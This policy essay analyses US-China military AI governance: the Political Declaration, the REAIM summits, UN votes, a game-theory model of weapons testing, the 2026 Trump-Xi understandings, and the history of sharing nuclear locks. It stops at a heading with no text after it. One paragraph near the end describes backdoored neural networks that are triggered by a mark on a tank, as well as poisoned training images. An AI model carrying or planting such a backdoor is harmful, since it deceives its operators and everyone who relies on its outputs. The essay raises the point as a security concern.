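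The Declaration also covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks point out that "military AI capabilities" include software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence. A government can therefore show that it is implementing the Declaration without revealing anything about its drones.

That is a weakness if the aim is to reassure a rival. Endorsing states promise to publish their commitment and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. According to Steene and Jenks, the auditing measure is not meant to let anyone outside a state's own defence establishment inspect its methods or data. If China endorsed the declaration, the Pentagon would learn very little about how the PLA tests its weapons.

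### Endorsements, meetings and the end of the process

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. About two weeks later the number was 45, according to Wang's South China Morning Post article *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put it at 47 later that month. Many of the endorsers were American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) also lists Libya and the Dominican Republic. Governments on good terms with Washington evidently found it easy to sign a non-binding text made up of sensible practices.

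The United States planned regular meetings of the endorsing states from early 2024. According to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, a senior State Department official said the meetings were meant to keep governments focused on the subject and on "building practical capacity". The meetings could have been more useful than the declaration's text, because officials who compare how they train operators or test software may learn something even if the principles are vague.

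The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. The process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written just before that summit in February 2026. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also treat the Declaration's practical work as over, and suggest that the REAIM summits, which countries other than the United States run, could take on some of it.

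The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the American endorsement, but it has shown no interest in reviving the meetings. According to Just Security, the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

Most of the corresponding US rules, at least in their last published versions, stayed in place after the diplomacy ended. American forces did not need the Declaration to adopt these practices, but their support for them was not enough to keep the meetings going once a new government lost interest in international rules.

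### The reasons for China's absence

Chinese officials do not appear to have explained in any detail why China stayed out of the Declaration. The closest to an official account comes from the February 2026 summit, where Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's summary of his remarks. Li wanted the United Nations to play "its due role" and governance to rest on broad consensus. He also wanted countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control. Li was describing what China wants from an agreement and, at least in the summary, did not give these as reasons for refusing one.

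The other explanations come from analysts and journalists. In 2023, analysts told the South China Morning Post that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, gave a fuller list of reasons in 2026, according to a summary by Geopolitechs. In Jin's view, China was sceptical of vague terms such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantages of countries that had started early. Jin also argued that the framework could entrench Western technological dominance, and that China, which was catching up quickly, needed to keep its freedom to develop and deploy military AI.

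Jin works for a Party newspaper, so these views are probably not far from official thinking, but they are still a reporter's inferences, and they concern the text of the 2026 summit rather than the American Declaration. Some of them also apply to the Declaration. It has "responsible" in its title but never defines the word, and a government that distrusts the United States might expect Washington to decide who counts as responsible. But vagueness also makes a text easier to sign, and China's own papers are vague about what human control requires.

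The fear that the Declaration would fix an American lead in place is harder to justify, because it does not limit the number, power or export of any country's weapons. It could still favour the leader, since rigorous testing is a greater burden for a country that lacks test sites, combat data and common standards. Chinese specialists complained about lacking all three in the articles that Bresnick reviewed. If China took the measures seriously, it might have to slow down more than the United States. But the effect would probably be small, because the Declaration is not binding and sets no minimum standard for the "appropriate and rigorous" testing it calls for.

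Perhaps the most obvious explanation for China's absence is that the United States wrote the declaration, although no Chinese official seems to have said so. Governments tend to discount a proposal because a rival made it. By signing, China would also have endorsed a list of American practices in a forum that the United States had created and would convene, and Washington could have presented the signature as acceptance of its leadership. China might lose nothing by adopting the practices, but signing would still be a political concession, which arguments for cooperation without concessions tend to leave out.

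### Whether China objects to the content

Most of the Declaration is compatible with China's papers, which also call for lawful use, trained operators and testing, and have stricter requirements for being able to stop a weapon. China has no stated policy on review by senior officials, but the Communist Party has little reason to oppose such review because it insists on commanding the army.

China might find the promise to release information less welcome, because it discloses so little about how it reviews weapons. However, Li told the 2026 summit that China would "maintain policy transparency", and the word "appropriate" would let Beijing publish only a short statement of principles.

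China's stronger complaint would be about what the Declaration leaves out. It gives the United Nations no role, prohibits no weapon, and does not ask major powers to renounce absolute military advantage. These omissions help explain why China was not enthusiastic, but not why it could not sign, since a government can endorse a modest text and still ask for more elsewhere. Judging by the documents, US authorship was a bigger obstacle for China than the ten measures themselves.

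### The summits of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Other countries' texts offer a way to check this. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have mostly been the work of middle powers. The Netherlands started them in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in 2026. If American authorship were the whole problem, one would expect China to sign the texts these summits produced.

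In 2023, about 60 countries, including China and the United States, backed the Call to Action at a summit in The Hague. The United States presented its own Declaration at the same summit, so China endorsed a general statement on responsible military AI at almost the same time as it was declining to join the American one.

In 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, a list of 20 actions, but China refused. According to Just Security, the main reason was a passage on keeping people involved in decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. China was therefore objecting to the content of a text that the United States had not sponsored alone. The same objection cannot explain China's absence from the Declaration, because the November 2023 text does not mention nuclear weapons.

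Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint was worded somewhat differently, but China evidently did not object to the basic principle. It may have preferred to affirm the principle with another nuclear power rather than accept it in a document meant for all states. Its later behaviour at the United Nations fits this reading. When Mexico introduced a resolution in October 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, no nuclear-armed state supported it, including China and the United States.

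In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit, in A Coruña, and 35 endorsed its Pathways to Action. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it, and Horowitz and Kahn report that both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Because 50 countries declined, little can be inferred about China in particular from its refusal.

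Jin offers two reasons that would apply to both powers. Rules on secret military systems are very hard to verify, so each side fears that the other will break them. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can write rules, so a general text has little practical value. The Declaration has both problems, since only a state's own staff may audit its systems.

Three summits are too few to show how much American authorship explains China's absence. Between 2023 and 2026, the texts moved from general principles towards implementation and relations between the great powers changed, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of authorship. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are also American allies, and China may see their texts as Western. Still, American authorship cannot be the only obstacle, because China has signed none of the summit texts since the first, which was also the most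 general.

The American administration also refused a text that it could largely have complied with. When it declined to sign in 2026, its domestic rules already covered much of the same ground.

### Votes at the United Nations

China has said repeatedly that it wants the United Nations to lead, and the UN has dealt with military AI in two separate series of resolutions. The hosts of the Seoul summit introduced one of these, on military AI in general, in 2024, and the United States voted for it that year. In 2025 the hosts proposed a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where governments could exchange views informally. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, but China did not.

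The American delegation, which did not complain about testing or training, argued that the resolution could start a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American forces. It also thought that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. A three-day discussion could hardly do any of this by itself, so the administration was objecting to where the discussion might lead. China may well have viewed the American Declaration the same way.

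The other series is about autonomous weapons. Austria introduced the first resolution in 2023, and it passed in committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The United States voted in favour and China abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that China was one of 15 countries that abstained in the December 2024 vote. The United States was not one of them, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

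Support has stayed high since. The General Assembly adopted the next resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The resolution urged governments to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

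China's abstentions weaken the argument that it stays out of the Declaration because it prefers the UN. The 2023 resolution was Austrian rather than American, went through the UN, and mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but China still abstained. This fits the analysts' 2023 judgment that China would rather discuss limits than accept them. However, China did not vote against the resolution, and the United States, not China, tried to stop the discussion on the broader 2025 resolution.

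### The review conference of November 2026

The formal talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and China addressed its papers to the members of this treaty. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the expert group's report that month as heavily watered down, and blames Russia and the United States. Magnus Løvold advocates a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

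The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates had to hold the whole conference informally, as a former UN nuclear official told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

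The majority then made concessions through Friday night. By about two in the morning, the text no longer promised a treaty, only a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The final decision gives governments until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

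None of these accounts names China among the countries that weakened the text, but that is weak evidence that China would have accepted a stronger one. A government with doubts can stay quiet under the consensus rule while others object, and China had said a year earlier that it would support a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature".

Some governments may now try to negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The model would be the Oslo Process, which produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 after talks under the convention had stalled. That treaty now has more than 100 parties, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could put political pressure on all three, but it would probably not bind the United States or China, the two rivals whose drones are most likely to meet in the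 South China Sea.

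## What an agreement adds to practices each side already wants

The American government stopped taking part in the Political Declaration's work in 2025, but it kept most of its own published rules on testing and control. A critic could conclude that the agreement never mattered. If two armed forces have their own reasons to test their weapons and keep the power to stop them, they will do so whether or not their governments sign anything. If they lose interest, an agreement without penalties won't make them continue.

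### Harmony and shallow agreements

The political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between harmony and cooperation, in *After Hegemony* (1984), sharpens this objection. In harmony, each government follows its own interests and happens to help the others reach their goals, so none has to change course. Cooperation is needed when governments' policies would otherwise get in each other's way, and it requires them to adjust those policies, usually by negotiating. Two armies that test their drones to protect their own troops are in harmony. If they then sign a promise to test their drones, they still aren't cooperating in Keohane's sense.

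George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a similar idea in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). States keep most of their agreements even though penalties are rare, and the three argued that this may be because states choose undemanding ones. Other scholars had concluded from the same record that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements can bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting and so need stronger enforcement. By this reasoning, a ban on weapons with all five of China's "unacceptable" characteristics might have perfect compliance and achieve almost nothing.

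An agreement's depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without it. Agreements can also deepen over time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries to halve their use of certain chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later amendments required them to stop. In that case, however, scientists could measure the damage, and companies were developing substitutes. Rivals would find it much harder to see whether more testing had made each other's drones safer.

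### A testing game

Suppose two rivals each send armed, uncrewed boats to the same sea, and each must decide how thoroughly to test its boats before a year of patrols. In an accident, a boat wrongly fires on one of the rival's ships and kills sailors. The boat's owner loses 200, mainly from lost equipment and diplomatic trouble. The rival loses 800, because the ship and the dead sailors are its own. These numbers are invented.

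| Testing | Cost of testing | Accident risk | Owner's expected accident loss | Owner's total | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 10 | 4% | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| High | 30 | 1% | 2 | 32 | 8 |

Each country also suffers from accidents with the other's boats, but testing its own boats can't change that. It therefore picks the testing level with the lowest total for the owner, which is medium. With both at medium, each bears 18 for its own boats and 32 for the other's, or 50 altogether.

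Here is what a country bears under each combination of medium and high:

| | Rival chooses medium | Rival chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| **Country chooses medium** | 50 | 26 |
| **Country chooses high** | 64 | 40 |

Both countries would rather be at 40 than at 50. But each saves 14 by choosing medium, whatever its rival does, so both end up at 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The critic is therefore right about the step from low to medium testing, which needs no agreement. The owner takes it to save 2 and incidentally saves the rival 48, so the two countries' interests are in harmony. The step from medium to high leaves the owner 14 worse off and saves the rival 24, so neither country will take it without some assurance that the other will too. An agreement on high testing would have depth, but it would also have the enforcement problem that Downs and his colleagues describe.

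The value of an agreement depends largely on whom the accidents hurt. High testing lowers the risk by three percentage points and costs the owner 14, so it benefits the two countries together only if an accident costs the rival more than about 467. If a weapon mostly endangers its owner's troops, an accident costs the rival far less than that. Friendly fire, such as the Patriot shootings of 2003, is the best evidence that armies have their own reasons to test, but it gives rivals little to negotiate about. They have more to gain from an agreement on weapons that encounter each other in peacetime, where self-interest is a weaker guide to how much each side should test.

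### What even a shallow agreement can add

An agreement on medium testing could still be useful, first by giving both countries the same definitions. Suppose both report an accident risk of 4 per cent, but one means per year and the other means per patrol. A boat with a 4 per cent risk on each of 50 patrols in a year has an 87 per cent chance of at least one accident that year. American and Chinese documents already use "reliability" differently, so each country could misread the other's test results even if both reported honestly.

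Encounter rules are a better answer to the critic. As the invented encounter at sea showed, two boats can fight even when both work as designed, and testing at home can't prevent that. The international collision rules tell two powered vessels that meet head-on to turn to starboard. Turning to port would work equally well if everyone did it. Captains give up nothing by following the rule, but no captain could have created it alone. Two governments that want the same outcome may likewise need an agreement to get it, so shared interests don't always amount to harmony.

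An incident channel also needs both governments to take part. One can install a telephone and train people to use it, but the other has to answer and know what kind of call to expect.

An agreement might also protect testing from pressure at home. In the game, a country saves only 2 by choosing medium testing over low. Suppose the official who sets the test budget expects to be in another job by the time of any accident, and counts the loss as 100 instead of 200. Low testing now seems to cost 10 and medium 14, so the official cuts the tests. This leaves the country worse off by 2 and its rival by 48. An agreement could prevent this if the official would lose more than 4 by breaking it, for instance because the defence ministry would have to justify the cut to legislators or allies.

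The United States had already endorsed the Political Declaration, which promises rigorous testing, when the Pentagon cut its independent test office in 2025. The Declaration set no minimum level of testing and did not require governments to explain reductions, so the cut did not clearly break it. An agreement would probably protect testing better if it named a specific practice, such as an independent check before troops receive a weapon, and required a government to notify the other side when it dropped that check. It would also be harder to negotiate.

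### Where self-interest can replace inspection

Arms control often depends on inspection, because each side gains by secretly keeping weapons the other has given up. A state would be especially reluctant to let a rival inspect a drone's software, because an inspector who learned how the drone recognises tanks might also learn how to fool it.

Some measures don't need inspectors, because a country that broke them would mostly hurt itself. In the game, a country that secretly dropped from medium to low testing would reduce its own payoff by 2. A navy whose boats turned to port when everyone else turned to starboard would lose boats in collisions. A government also has little reason to break a promise to keep its leaders able to stop a drone during a peacetime patrol, since without that control the drone could drag them into a fight.

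Self-interest makes deliberate cheating less likely, but it doesn't prevent neglect, because the people in charge may not recognise the interest or act on it. The US Army had strong reasons to fix the Patriot's classification errors before 2003 but failed to do so.

High testing still needs inspection, because a country saves 14 by cheating and the accident record won't quickly expose it. A country has a 66 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident if the yearly risk is 4 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if the risk is 1 per cent. A rival that saw ten years without an accident would therefore learn little about which level of testing the country had used.

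Repeating the game helps only if cheating is discovered fairly soon. Suppose both countries test at the high level every year until one discovers that the other has cut back, and then both return to medium permanently. The country that cheats saves 14 a year until it is discovered and loses 10 a year afterwards. If discovery takes one year, complying is better for a country that values each year at least 58 per cent as much as the year before. If discovery takes five years, the figure rises to 90 per cent. A government that expects a war or an election soon may not value later years that highly.

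A government would usually want armed drones that lose contact with their operators to fly home in peacetime but carry on with an attack in wartime, and engineers might need only a software update to switch between the two. Self-interest could therefore be largely enough to make each side keep a promise about peacetime behaviour, but a promise about wartime behaviour would need a kind of inspection that neither military is likely to accept.

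### Why a rival's offer looks worse

A measure that requires no sacrifice from a government can still look like a concession if a rival proposed it. One cause is what psychologists call reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it.

In a study from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers attributed the same plan to President Reagan, to a group of policy analysts or to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of the people who thought it was Reagan's, 90 per cent considered it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent when it was attributed to the analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev. In 2002, Ifat Maoz and her colleagues found a similar effect with a real peace plan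 written by Israel's government. Israeli Jews rated it lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

These were passers-by giving a quick opinion. Diplomats have more time and can ask experts to read the text, but their leaders still have to defend it to a public that may react as the passers-by did.

Some of the suspicion is also reasonable, because a rival is unlikely to propose something that harms it and may know things that the other side doesn't. Suppose an American government proposes high testing for both countries, but China would have to build new test ranges first, which would raise its testing cost from 30 to 50. The total cost to the United States would fall from 50 to 40, while the total cost to China would rise from 50 to 60. Chinese officials would be right to distrust that offer even if the Americans had made it in good faith. But it is a mistake to assume that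 whatever helps a rival must hurt one's own side, since both countries would gain 10 from the same proposal if their testing costs were equal.

One way for governments to make an offer look less like the rival's is to issue parallel statements, in which each announces its own policy in its own words instead of signing the other's text. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. This was much faster than negotiating a treaty, but it included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. More recently, Biden and Xi affirmed a principle without a treaty in 2024, when they stated that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

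Technical talks can also help, because engineers can compare ways of testing a camera in snow without appearing to make concessions. The naval staffs who negotiated the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea benefited from working away from public attention. However, engineers can't promise what their governments will deploy, and governments can cancel the talks whenever relations worsen.

Neutral authorship has the most direct support from the research, since the analysts' plan did nearly as well as Reagan's. But the United States was not the only sponsor of the Seoul summit's text, and China still rejected it because of its content. A neutral author removes only the resistance that arises because a rival wrote the text.

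### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China partly tested these ideas in the autumn of 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. During the visit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with the talks on AI that the two governments had just held. The talks were apparently easier to hold quietly, even though they required no concessions.

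After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI dialogue seventh. According to the list, the two sides would discuss "risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet with the same content as the Chinese list, except for one term. The fact sheet says the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. A difference in wording like this lets each government present the result as its own, and it does little harm as long as both know they mean the same thing.

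More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to warrant a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. That description seems to fit a commercial model breaking into foreign computers better than a naval drone opening fire.

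The drone might fall under a separate arrangement. China Military also reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. For the uncrewed boats in the South China Sea, this could be the more valuable arrangement because it would connect the people who command them. But a drone that misfires because of faulty AI is both a military crisis and an AI incident, and an officer with only minutes to respond shouldn't have to work out which number to call.

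Even with a working channel, a rival might not believe a message saying that an attack was a mistake, since a government could say the same about an attack it had ordered. An honest message would be more convincing if the sender also took a visible step that weakened its own position, such as withdrawing for a week every boat that runs the same software. The two governments could agree on that step in advance, which is another way an agreement could be useful without limiting any weapon.

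CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups because such groups could keep disputes from escalating. Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These exchanges would be close to the early steps that CSET proposed in 2020, but Bessent was discussing models that companies release and did not mention tests of weapons.

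### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

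The official Chinese account, as related in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't define them.

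No joint text on military decisions appears to exist, so the public evidence for the understanding is an interview with Bessent, an American official who is not responsible for the armed forces. He may well have reported the conversation accurately, and Xi's remark about human control is consistent with his account. But the Chinese government has not publicly committed to that account, and could later say that Xi only repeated a position China has held since 2021.

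Bessent's own sentences also differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision, but the next covers only major actions. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a commander sends a loitering drone over a valley, and it finds and destroys a tank without asking anyone. Read literally, the first sentence forbids this, because the software decided to attack that tank. Such a ban would be a large change for the United States, whose directive allows these weapons after review. The later sentences probably permit the attack, because destroying one tank is not a major operation and a person launched the drone. On that reading, an army could even send a thousand drones, as long as a person ordered the offensive.

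The word "major" is also a problem because small attacks can have serious consequences. Sinking a patrol vessel with an uncrewed boat is a small action by military standards, but it could start a war. A limit based on the size of the attack would miss the accidents that worry specialists on escalation, while nobody could apply a limit based on consequences until afterwards.

"Involved" could mean that a person approves each target, watches with the power to stop the attack, or approved the plan the week before. It could also cover an officer who has 30 seconds to accept a software recommendation. Bessent did not specify whose involvement counts, whether defences such as the Patriot in automatic mode are exempt, or whether a simple image-recognition network is "super intelligence". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side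 has explained how the understanding will work.

The narrower version has almost no depth by the standard of Downs and his colleagues. No American president wants software to launch a major operation on its own, and the Chinese Communist Party has insisted for about a century on commanding its army. Self-interest can replace inspection here because a breach would first harm the leader who lost control. The broader version would have considerable depth, so neither military is likely to accept it without a long argument about verification.

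The episode does support one part of the case for cooperation without concessions. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and the meeting still went ahead. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead. He evidently didn't think an American audience would see human involvement as a favour to China. Xi could use a phrase Chinese diplomats had used for years. Because each side kept its own wording, neither appeared to give way, but they had no agreed meaning.

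So far the understanding lacks most of what an agreement could add to practices both sides already want. It defines no terms and sets no rule for encounters. It also offers little protection against pressure at home, because it has no text that would make it harder for a Pentagon official to shorten a review. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could supply some of what is missing, and so could the AI dialogue if people who test weapons take part. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their officials could usefully start by writing down which of Bessent's sentences the two presidents agreed to, and whether what they agreed to applies to a drone that chooses which tank to attack.

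## Sharing safety methods with a rival

If American and Chinese weapons engineers start meeting, someone will have to decide what they may tell each other. Supporters of openness usually cite the United States telling the Soviet Union in the early 1960s about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, later head of RAND, and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which he served, have called for an AI equivalent.

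### American locks and Soviet weapons

The United States invented the locks for its own use. Around 1960, a congressional inspection team found allied aircraft at NATO bases in Europe loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. At one base, only an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine could have stopped the foreign pilot from leaving with the bombs. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all the weapons in NATO commands. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked an electrical circuit, and others blocked the space where a vital part had to go.

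In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in general terms in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The speech was public, so Soviet officials could read it, but knowing about the locks would not give them the codes. According to some accounts, scientists from the two countries also discussed the locks privately. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes the disclosure to a clear shared benefit and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without giving away weapon secrets.

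The effect of the disclosure is much less clear. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons centrally from the beginning. At first it did this mainly by storing warheads away from the missiles and bombers, although ships' crews had custody of nuclear torpedoes at sea. Devices like permissive action links came "much later". Two experts told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that by then all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership.

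The Soviet Union did adopt such locks, but not necessarily because of an American speech. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their officers, much as the Chinese Communist Party does. Storing warheads apart from missiles also stopped being enough in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union began keeping missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Still, the speech had almost no downside for the United States, so even a small chance of preventing an unauthorised launch would have justified it.

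### Ding's four cases

The United States has not always been so willing to share. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) used archives and interviews to compare four cases and explain why its willingness varied.

| Possible recipient | Technology | Earlier technical contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Very little | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990s | Advanced locks | Limited | It did not share them |
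| Pakistan, around 2001 | Advanced locks | Very little | It did not share them |
| Russia, 1990s and 2000s | Complex warhead safety and security | Long and close | It shared them |

Ding argues that simple ideas and complex devices have to be shared in different ways. A competent engineer who hears that a bomb can have a combination lock can design such a lock without help. But designers later buried the locks deep inside the warhead and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. An American who helped a rival fit one of these later locks would need to know how the rival's warhead works, and might reveal how American warheads work. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people gain it from experience and can't easily write it down.

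Scientists need to work together for a long time before they can pass on complex technology. They have to learn whom they can trust and how to discuss a problem without revealing secrets. American and Russian nuclear scientists had built this kind of relationship by the mid-1990s. They had met through the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured one of the other's nuclear tests.

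American contact with China was much more limited. From 1994 to 1999, American nuclear laboratories ran an exchange with Chinese institutes, including the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. The scientists held workshops, compiled a glossary of terms and built a model facility in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. But the funding paid for the equivalent of only about 2.2 full-time staff, and the United States never shared its advanced locks. The exchange ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing American nuclear secrets. Specialists have since rejected many of the committee's central claims.

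### Political cost, proliferation and hidden access

Ding argued against two more familiar explanations, that governments refuse to share safety methods when sharing would be politically damaging or when it might help spread nuclear weapons.

Political risk explains the end of the Chinese exchange well, but it explains the Soviet case less well, because Kennedy's officials were helping their main enemy just after the two countries had nearly gone to war. However, a speech in general terms is easier to defend than a visit to a weapons laboratory. The fear of proliferation fits Pakistan best. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other countries to build nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American officials worried that better locks would encourage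 Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

This explanation is weaker for China, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power. RAND accepts Ding's view that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with both China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing.

However, technical contact depends on politics. American scientists could work closely with Russians in the 1990s because the Cold War was over and Congress was paying for it, whereas the accusations of 1999 cut off their contact with the Chinese. Political risk may therefore explain both the contact and the sharing. With only four cases, all American and nuclear, it is hard to separate the effect of political risk from that of contact. Ding's argument about complexity is still plausible, because it explains why the Soviet case needed so little contact.

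The recipient may also refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan the locks after the attacks of September 2001 but decided that it could not. The Times also reported that Pakistani officials suspected American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report distorted and said its "red lines" on such help had always been clear, but also described Pakistan as trying to learn from other countries' best practices. So Pakistan was willing to learn general methods but did not want American devices in its warheads.

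The fear of hidden access is even more reasonable with AI, because whoever trains a neural network can make it behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. An American network might recognise every tank in Chinese tests but miss any tank with a certain mark on its turret. Doctored training images can have the same effect, so the PLA would be wise to reject American training images too. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a rival could plant such a backdoor in jointly developed tools for checking compliance with agreements. They suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, but no army would develop its targeting software that way.

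### What could be exchanged on military AI

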